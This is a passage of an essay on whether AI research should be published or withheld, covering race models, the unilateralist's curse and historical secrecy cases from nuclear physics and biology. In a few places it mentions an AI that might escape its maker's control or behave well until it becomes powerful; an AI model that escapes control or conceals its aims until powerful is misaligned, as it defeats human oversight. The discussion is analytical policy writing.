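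Krakovna discussed Bostrom's paper in August 2016, when people worried about AI safety were divided between those who feared concentrated power and those who feared misuse. She took him to mean that sharing strategic information was probably good in both the short and the long term, while sharing technical information was good in the short term but could later intensify a race. This slightly simplifies Bostrom's view, because she counted forecasts as strategic information and he thought openness about them had mixed effects. She also proposed that the leading AI companies agree on joint guidelines for what they would share. Such guidelines would let both groups argue about particular items, though they would not settle which fear was more justified.

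### The 2018 report on malicious use

Bostrom was mainly concerned with a superintelligence that might be decades away. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) left out accidents and races between well-meaning developers, and considered what criminals, terrorists and oppressive governments could do with AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. The case for withholding some research therefore no longer depended on a hard takeoff.

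The report had 26 authors, led by Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Others came from OpenAI (including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei), universities, a security think tank and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and feasible.

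Brundage and colleagues made four main recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses of AI.
2. AI researchers should take seriously that others may misuse their work, let this influence what they study, and alert the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application.
3. The field should adopt good practices from areas with more experience of dual-use research, such as computer security.
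4. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including ethicists, businesses, security experts and the general public.

None of these was a call for researchers to stop publishing. Separately, as a question for further study, Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes withhold or delay a finding for security reasons. They described three main ways to do this, and stressed that openness had clear benefits.

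The first was a risk assessment before publication, in which researchers would ask what might happen if everyone had a new capability and then decide how much to release. They could give a vague description, an outline of the algorithm, or the full code with a trained model and instructions. Each step towards full release reduces the skill and computing power a stranger needs to reproduce the result. Several companies and research groups might want a program that imitates a particular person's voice, but criminals could use it for fraud. In such a case, a coordinating institution might hold back the details until there were adequate safeguards, while making sure the inventors still got the credit.

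Such an assessment requires people to predict misuse, and Brundage and colleagues did not know whether anyone could do this with confidence. They also wondered whether it was too early to start. Holding back a handful of papers would do the field little harm, but doing so routinely would slow researchers down and make legitimate applications harder to build.

The second was central access to a running system, which companies already sold for image recognition. The developer can limit the number of requests, which makes large automated fraud more expensive, and can take legal action against customers who break the terms. But a determined customer might reconstruct the model by sending many requests and studying the answers. Honest researchers also cannot examine how the program works, and cheaper computing may eventually let outsiders build their own version.

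Central access also gives the provider a great deal of power. Some people at the workshop thought this concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. The report covered only direct misuse, so it left this threat aside, but anyone choosing between central access and publication has to weigh both.

The third option was to share risky results only with a group of trusted organisations. Members might have to show that their computers were secure and agree to random inspections by each other or an outside agency. They could study, for instance, an AI that finds weaknesses in software, and repair the weaknesses before criminals learned of them. If they decided that wider release would do no harm, they would publish. More people would examine the program than in a single laboratory, which was part of the benefit Goertzel and Pitt claimed for open code, but the group could still exclude anyone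 it did not trust.

Brundage and colleagues did not expect any attempt to restrict code to succeed completely. Some researchers would not comply, and a well-funded attacker could steal what it wanted. They thought restrictions could still reduce the danger from less capable attackers, if combined with more secure systems and better-informed policymakers. This aim was more modest than that of the Singularity Institute, which thought a single leak might be enough to end the world. It also made partial secrecy easier to justify, because delaying many less capable attackers is useful even if a few well-funded ones get through. OpenAI tried several of these ideas with GPT-2 the following year.

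### Who decides, and who can check

Someone has to decide about each item, and outsiders cannot properly check a decision to withhold something they are not allowed to see. A laboratory might say that a model is too dangerous to release when it wants to keep the model from competitors. It might also sincerely overestimate its judgement. Bostrom had noticed this problem. He wrote that an exceptionally altruistic and careful group might do better to keep less careful people out, but added that most groups would think this described them, whether it did or not.

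Bostrom had discussed a more general version of the objection in 2011, quoting the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz. Kantrowitz argued that people inside a secretive organisation get power and status from what they know, so they naturally see publication as a threat to security. Bostrom agreed that outsiders often have reason to doubt insiders who insist on secrecy, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

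Brundage and colleagues argued that nobody should cite the risk of misuse to justify more secrecy than it requires, for instance when the real motive is commercial. They wanted laboratories that withheld results to state their reasons publicly, so that others could evaluate them. This would expose weak excuses, but it would work less well for the most dangerous results, because a reason specific enough to check may reveal what makes the result dangerous.

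Under the plan for sharing within a trusted group, an outside agency could inspect the members and see what the public cannot. Bostrom suggested that a neutral third party might monitor the progress of competing projects and help settle disputes. Such oversight would catch a laboratory that lied to its partners, but the public would still have to trust the inspectors. Brundage and colleagues proposed that the group itself should agree on the inspectors, and a group with a shared interest in secrecy might choose lenient ones.

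Outsiders can do some of the checking before a laboratory has anything to hide. The laboratory can publish who makes its decisions and by what rules, as Bostrom favoured. Guidelines like those Krakovna suggested would at least let outsiders point out when a company had not done what it promised. But guidelines are of little use if, as she feared, nobody can easily tell whether the company followed them.

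In 2011 Bostrom had described two broader responses without choosing between them. In the first, society would decide which research to promote and which to discourage, and would include outsiders in the decision because scholars tend to favour their own field. In the second, people would remain committed to free inquiry even though some true information does harm. He thought the best reason for refusing all exceptions might itself be an information hazard, which he called a norm hazard. Convenient exceptions may weaken the habit of seeking and reporting the truth. If no exceptions were allowed, nobody would need to trust a laboratory's decision to withhold a result, but criminals would get the dangerous results too.

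## Does openness make races and reckless releases more likely? Two models

In 2013, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute built mathematical models of two common worries about openness. In one, rival teams neglect safety to finish first. In the other, people each decide alone whether to release something, and a harmful release can be likely even though they all want what is best for everyone.

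### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the precautions the other teams took.

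| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| *c* | A team's capability | 0 to µ, with every value equally likely |
| µ | How much capability matters compared with cutting corners | Above 0 |
| *s* | The safety level a team chooses | 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| *e* | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success | 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |

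A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If µ is 0.5, that point is enough for the weakest team to beat the strongest, but if µ is 10, it rarely changes the winner. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

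Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, so the lower safety also reduces its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = µ/(*en*), so each team chooses that level of safety, or 1 if that is smaller. With two teams, enmity of 1 and µ of 2, both teams choose total safety and there is no risk of disaster.

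If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. The general solution for a team's safety level is *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. In this example, that is half the team's capability. The stronger team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3, and the chance of disaster is one in three.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap between the top two teams divided by *e*, again up to 1. Say the two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it drops all its precautions and scores 1.2. The leader can then raise its safety level only to 0.3 before its rival catches up, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If each team had known only its own capability, the leader would have chosen a safety level of 0.75,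 for a risk of 25%.

Public knowledge has the opposite effect when the teams are far apart. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.6, the leader can see that its rival cannot win, so it takes every precaution. With private knowledge, it would have accepted a 10% risk. But in this example the gap is too small for the leader to be completely safe three-quarters of the time, and the average risk is 42%.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for some other cases:

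| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the danger grows the more the teams know about each other. The third row is an exception, and they acknowledged later in the paper that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are low. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but a laboratory can hardly avoid learning something about its own abilities. Its practical choice is whether to tell others, and neither option is always safer in the model.

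### Publishing code is a different act

The model covers openness about capabilities. Nobody in it releases source code, so it does not directly answer the question that divided Yudkowsky and Goertzel.

Published code would probably change the other quantities. It could narrow the capability gap between teams, which is how Bostrom later connected openness to a tighter race, and it could let new teams enter. In the extreme case, two teams know they have exactly the same capability, so the gap and the winner's safety level are both zero.

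But sharing might also make the teams less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues recommended sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to build trust, and warned that secrecy could make this harder. Published safety techniques might also let teams take precautions with less loss of speed, whereas in the model each point of safety always reduces speed by a point. Anyone who uses the paper to argue against open source has to show that the harm from the narrower gap outweighs these benefits.

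A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* doubted that safety and speed were so directly opposed, because developers may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. This is plausible for ordinary faults, which customers notice. The argument is less reassuring about an AI that works well until it becomes powerful, the case Yudkowsky and Alexander feared.

### Later models of the race

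Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck, so that a team whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A team with a lead of 0.3 has a 57% chance of winning if *m* is 1, and 95% if *m* is 10.

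In an example with two countries and enmity of 0.9, they found that public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher. When a small lead guarantees little, close rivals have less reason to cut corners, and countries that discover they are far apart still compete less. The 2013 warning about public information therefore applies mainly to races in which a small lead almost settles the outcome.

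Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not see the real arsenal, believed it was far behind, and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Public knowledge could also drive a race, as when the launch of the satellite Sputnik pushed the United States into a space race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one historical case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge, so the cases show that each pattern can occur, but not how often.

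In both models, each team also chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what its rivals do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm may then hold back because it expects its rival to hold back too, and to resume racing if the firm doesn't.

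This arrangement depends on each firm being able to see what the other is doing. If new capabilities stay hidden for a while, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. At intermediate levels of risk, mutual restraint fails if this delay is long enough. If the risk is very low, the firms race even without a delay, and if it is high enough, restraint can last however long the delay is.

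Here secrecy makes racing more likely, the reverse of the 2013 result for fierce rivals. AI companies watch each other and change their plans, so the 2026 assumptions seem closer to their situation. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that an AI poses no danger until its maker deploys it, which is doubtful if the AI might escape its maker's control. They also assume that safety research advances at the same rate whatever firms do, so firms can't speed it up by spending more.

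Economic models also disagree about whether convincing rivals of the danger would slow them down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), both sides race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because they would share the loss equally and it drops out of their calculations. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms hold back according to how quickly the risk grows as they advance, so even a severe risk does not stop them if it stays constant.

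*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some experimental evidence on how people behave in such a race. The analysis covered 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also had a higher immediate payoff, but they increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

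Fernández Domingos and Han's two main predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Looking at the data afterwards, they found that players made more unsafe moves after their opponent had made one, and when they were falling behind. The first effect was fairly robust, but the second was statistically weak. Both fit the idea that a close rival makes people careless. But players risked only their own losses, and the experiment did not vary how much they knew about each other, so it cannot show whether openness would have made them safer.

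### When the most optimistic person decides

The other model does not depend on rivalry. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) opens with a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, or help someone build a terrible weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

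*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, journal version 2016) models a situation in which *N* people each estimate the value of a release to the world, with a random error in each estimate. Anyone who thinks the value is positive goes ahead. If the release is actually harmful, and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one person releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

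If ten people each have a one-in-ten chance of error, the probability that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the harmful release happens about 65% of the time. Nobody has to be selfish or biased for this to happen. The outcome depends on the highest of the ten estimates, even though their average may be quite accurate.

A mistaken release is most likely when the harm is small enough that reasonable people could disagree about whether to release. If the harm is as large as a typical error in judging it (one standard deviation), each person gets it wrong about 16% of the time, and with four people there is about a 50% chance that at least one will release. If the harm is three times as large, that chance is only about 1%, even with ten people.

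Even a small chance of error matters when many people could make it. If all 72 AGI projects in the 2020 survey held the same dangerous design and each had a 1% chance of wrongly publishing it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 52%. This assumes their mistakes are independent, but researchers who read the same papers and talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes. If all 72 always made the same decision, the chance would be 1%.

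### How to lift the curse

One person's caution reduces the risk very little. If one of the ten decides never to release anything, the risk from the other nine is still 61%. Bostrom and colleagues therefore proposed a "principle of conformity", under which everyone in this position becomes less willing to act alone, and described three ways to follow it.

People can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts, as the student Connor Leahy did in 2019 before deciding not to release his copy of GPT-2. Sharing is difficult if people do not know who else has the same result, or if discussing a dangerous idea would spread it.

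They can also correct their own estimates. A person who wants to release something should ask what it would mean if everyone else had decided against it, because the decision only matters in that case. In an example where the values of possible releases vary about as much as the errors in estimating them, one person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimate is above zero. With two people, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could usually make such calculations.

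The remaining approach is to keep one's opinion but let somebody else decide. Even letting the tallest person decide would reduce the ten chances of error to one, and the risk from 65% to 10%. A majority vote does much better. If the errors are independent, six or more of the ten would wrongly vote for release only about once in 7,000 times. Where people cannot hold a vote, each can try to predict the result and follow it. Existing laws and customs may also serve this purpose, although a national law only moves the problem to the country with the most permissive rules.

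Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues noted that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to carry it out. This is a serious problem for AI, because a vote among those able to release an AGI would leave out researchers who had refused to build one. The people a release would affect also have a claim to vote.

### When one person can block a good release

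The curse works in the opposite direction if everyone has to agree. Suppose a release would be beneficial, but any of ten people can veto it and each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. The same formula gives a 65% chance that somebody blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues compared this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can stop a resolution.

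A group that agrees to share dangerous AI research only among its members could easily end up withholding too much. This happens if every member has a veto over wider publication, even when all of them sincerely want to help the public. A majority vote is a fairly good way to avoid both withholding too much and publishing too much, but members would have to accept decisions they thought were wrong.

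### Objections to the curse

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raised a strong objection to their argument, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably opposed leaking them. A critic used this concession against them in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*.

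They replied that successful dissent may be easier to remember than failed dissent, such as when a wealthy Australian grazier released a few rabbits for hunting in 1859. They also argued that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so that discouragement may be weaker. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the advice depend on how cautious a field already is, and AI researchers in the 2010s generally published by default.

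A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objected to the common belief that the curse affects any group of people who can each act alone. It affects people who follow their own estimates without allowing for the others. Bostrom and colleagues had already said that sufficiently rational people could avoid it, so the objection mainly corrects how later writers used the idea.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the mathematics but thought that institutions often handle the problem already. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. He thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI, unlike the AI of 2016, would involve all three. His drug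 example also suggests judging an AI release by whether anyone can still stop the harm after publication, which is usually impossible with source code or model weights.

### What would have to be measured

Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to publish the code for a new training method. To apply the race models, it would need to know how far behind its rivals are, how much the code would help them catch up, how long proper safety work takes, and whether a small lead would decide the race. If testing takes three months, publication might leave enough time if the nearest rival is a year behind, but might not if the rival is four months behind. The laboratory would also need to know how quickly competitors notice each other's progress, since that determines whether they can match each other's restraint.

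*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) shows what such an estimate might look like for misuse. For five real models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, it compares releasing each model to everybody at once with releasing it to defenders first, while attackers still have the previous generation. The benefit to society depended on the gap in capability between generations, not on how capable the newest model was. Because the inputs were uncertain, the calculation had to cover many possible values.

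To apply the unilateralist's curse model, the laboratory would have to estimate how many others could publish the same thing, how often they misjudge such releases, and how much their mistakes overlap. Reviewers could record independent predictions before a series of releases, and someone could later compare these with the harm that followed. This would show how often people wrongly approve a release, but how often they wrongly block one would be much harder to learn, because nobody sees what a withheld result would have done.

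## What nuclear physics and biology showed about keeping results secret

People in the AI debate also looked to history to learn how scientists behave when a colleague asks them not to publish, which mathematical models cannot show. Scott Alexander compared open-source AI to an atomic bomb that anyone could build from car parts. In 2015 MIRI published two historical studies by its researcher Katja Grace, one on the physicist Leo Szilard and one on a 1975 conference about genetic engineering. Others pointed to biologists' experience with dangerous viruses.

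### Szilard and the fission papers of 1939

Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. If a neutron hit an atom and released two more, those could hit other atoms, and the energy released would grow enormously. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and one or two other countries, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based on interviews and the participants' letters.

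Leading British physicists thought Szilard's reaction would not work, and they were right about the version he had in mind. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, described Szilard as half crank and half visionary and said that no experiment supported the speculations in his patent. Szilard's colleagues therefore had good reasons to ignore a warning that turned out to be important. The people who warned about AI in 2000 could take some encouragement from this, but it is hard to tell at the time whether a warning like Szilard's will turn out to be right.

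In January 1939 Szilard learned that other physicists had split uranium atoms with neutrons. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both of them wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. Yudkowsky later made the same distinction when he contrasted forecasters with designers.

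On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that he might cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published evidence that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs.

Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he gave way to Szilard and another physicist, Edward Teller, and asked the journal to delay publication. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, and a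 chain reaction depends on that number. He also thought Joliot would eventually have to agree to secrecy, since he was giving the Americans his results without seeing theirs.

Szilard and his friends soon had a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. The manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, went along although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

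Joliot refused to keep his results secret. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues also expected nuclear power long before nuclear bombs, and they needed to publish first to raise money for that work. As far as they knew, the plan for secrecy came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia physics. The French group doubted that everyone would follow it or that private copies would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the French discovery. Szilard cabled that the Washington result was different and harmless, but Joliot replied that he wanted to publish.

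The French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission appeared on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. Weart concludes that the secrecy plan failed "after coming within an inch of success". That may overstate how close it came, because the discovery of fission was already public and several groups were working on it. Secrecy could probably have delayed these groups, but not prevented them from finding how many neutrons fission releases.

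One laboratory's refusal was enough to end Szilard's plan to withhold results, as in the unilateralist's curse. But Joliot refused partly because he expected others to publish if he did not, and not only because he viewed publication more favorably than everyone else. Weart suggests that the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Like Szilard, a small institute that asks AI laboratories to withhold their work has to convince each of them that the others will comply.

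### American physicists close their journals

After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to publish. Szilard withheld his paper on how to build a reactor. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing, since they had not yet established their reputations. At a meeting in April 1940, he asked the government's uranium committee for help, and an admiral there suggested that the scientists could censor themselves.

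In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper in which he argued that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to an atomic bomb. He agreed to hold the paper back. In June, however, two physicists at Berkeley who had not connected their research with fission published the first step of the same process.

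These two papers show a weakness in any system that relies on authors to recognise their own dangerous results. In AI, Yudkowsky had said he could not tell which parts of his design would be enough for a hard takeoff. A reviewer who sees many unpublished papers is better placed to make the connection, but only if authors know they should submit them.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began setting up such a review around the beginning of June, shortly before the Berkeley paper appeared. He wrote to journal editors and proposed that a committee of scientists read papers on fission before publication and circulate sensitive ones among a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish these papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled all American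 publication on fission, with no government participation.

As German troops were defeating France, Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier. Unlike Szilard the year before, Breit also belonged to an official scientific body and could approach the journals in its name. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, which made the system easier to run.

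### What the graphite measurement was worth

The most famous secret of this period, a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, slightly predated Breit's committee. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was far easier to obtain than the alternative, heavy water. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked them not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw their group, eventually asked him to keep it secret.

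German scientists later measured graphite themselves, concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart wrote that publishing Fermi's withheld figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) makes that much less likely. The paper goes back to the German reports and corrects both sides' measurements with modern data. The measurements are in millibarns (mb), and a higher number means a material absorbs more neutrons.

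| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| German graphite, measured by Walther Bothe in 1941 | 9.2 mb | 7.7 mb |
| American graphite made for the first reactor in 1942 | 5.0 mb | 4.1 mb |
| Pure carbon, as first measured by Fermi and Anderson in 1940 | 3.0 mb | 3.2 mb |

Bothe estimated that carbon itself accounted for 7.5 mb of his total, close to the limit of 7.8 mb that a colleague had calculated for a working reactor. Much of the absorption actually came from boron, an impurity. If Fermi had published his value, the Germans would have learned that pure carbon was suitable. But Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, found the boron within months, and the German army acknowledged it in its February 1942 review. The army rejected graphite anyway because it considered purer material practically impossible to make.

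Park and colleagues think this was a reasonable decision. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of every kind. The Americans had nearly given up on graphite too. They succeeded after finding unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and getting the government to put their order ahead of all other production.

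A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that his company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, so the Germans might have looked harder for it if they had known the answer earlier. Weart also thought that publication could have redirected British and Soviet scientists, whom the newer study does not discuss. But the study's evidence makes it hard to believe that keeping the result secret stopped a German reactor.

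Grace reached a similar conclusion about Szilard's efforts as a whole. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarised her findings, which it said nobody had separately vetted. It reported that Szilard probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events could have gone, but that this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI had commissioned the study to check a popular story in which one person foresees a dangerous technology and reduces the risk. Szilard foresaw the technology and got results withheld, but there is little evidence that this changed what Germany built.

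### Recombinant DNA: stopping experiments

Biologists in the 1970s had a different problem. They feared they might accidentally create a new disease by combining DNA from different organisms, which they had learned to do, into what is known as recombinant DNA. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into the bacterium, but did not go ahead after another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected.

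The next year Herbert Boyer described a method that made such combinations much easier. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments, and every laboratory appears to have complied. Some 150 people, including 16 journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). They recommended that most of the research continue under safety rules matched to its risk, and that a few experiments wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biology, made the rules a condition of its grants.

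The restrictions agreed at Asilomar applied to experiments and left scientists free to publish. They are therefore weak evidence for keeping AI research secret, but a useful precedent for researchers who want to agree on what not to build. The Future of Life Institute held a meeting on AI at the same conference centre in 2017.

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, compared the episode with efforts to prepare for advanced AI. In both cases people had to judge an unfamiliar danger from speculative arguments, and a single mistake could be too severe to learn from. But the biologists worried about experiments they could do immediately, while people concerned about AI were often preparing for something more than fifteen years away. Prominent biologists also led the effort, whereas AI researchers rarely led work on AI risks.

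It is hard to say whether Asilomar prevented any harm, because recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe. Grace considered what better laboratory procedures would have achieved if it had been dangerous. If an organism escaped about once a month and the procedures halved that rate, they would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache. But if one escape were enough to devastate civilisation, they would only delay the devastation by about a month. Restrictions on AI software have the same limitation if a single leak is enough for disaster.

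Grace also found reasons to doubt the scientists' judgement. Berg and others noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack thought he would probably have explained away his own worries if his research had been at stake. Many participants wanted to avoid government regulation, and the organisers edited the conference's statement after the vote. An AI laboratory that reviews its own releases is likely to have similar biases.

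Even so, informal pressure worked surprisingly well. Companies had no legal duty to follow the NIH rules but did so anyway, apparently more carefully than many universities. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, suspected that such a consensus would be harder to reach today because competition is more intense and the field is larger. AI in the 2010s was also a large and intensely competitive field.

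### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 American scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the US government published its full genome in GenBank, a public database. Within days the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil called the decision "extremely dangerous" and asked officials to remove the data, according to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005).

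Kurzweil then wrote a newspaper article, *A recipe for destruction*, with Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had argued in 2000 that people should give up some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Kurzweil and Joy (2005) argued that the genome was in effect the design of a weapon of mass destruction. In a passage reproduced by Boing Boing (2005), they wrote that no responsible scientist would publish precise plans for an atomic bomb, and that publishing the genome was even more dangerous, partly because a virus would be easier to make. Making a virus requires no rare raw materials, whereas someone with plans for a bomb still needs plutonium or enriched uranium.

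In an extract circulated by the Politech mailing list, Kurzweil and Joy suggested that scientists could publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why the virus was so deadly, but share the exact genome only with researchers who gave suitable security assurances. They also wanted international agreements to limit such publications and a large programme to develop defences against viruses. The Foresight Institute relayed the protest to people interested in nanotechnology under the headline *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication*, describing the virus as a small machine of the kind those readers hoped to build.

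They were right that making a virus takes no uranium, but they may have made the remaining steps sound too easy. Making a working virus from a published sequence still takes skill and a laboratory. The US government had recently set up a biosecurity board, which reviewed the research before publication and supported its release. No attack with the 1918 virus is known to have followed, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, since such attacks are rare and the genome is still available. Kurzweil's request to remove the genome came too late, because anyone could already have copied it.

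### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The same board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, faced a harder case six years later. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered H5N1, a bird-flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Both teams wanted to learn which mutations to look for in wild birds. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

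In December 2011 the board asked them to publish their conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Officials would pass those details to researchers who needed them. This resembled what Kurzweil and Joy had proposed for the 1918 virus, and the sharing within a trusted group that Brundage and colleagues later described for AI. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on this type of experiment, which they extended until January 2013.

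The plan for partial publication failed much sooner. Nobody had a workable system for deciding who should receive the missing details, or for keeping them secret afterwards. In February, a World Health Organization meeting attended mainly by influenza experts favoured full publication. In March the board looked at revised versions of both papers and changed its mind, voting unanimously to support Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. The papers appeared in full in May and June 2012.

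The board had some new information, including a clearer account of how dangerous the viruses were to ferrets. But one member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce a vote for publication. The 12–6 split suggests that informed people could read the same paper and reasonably disagree.

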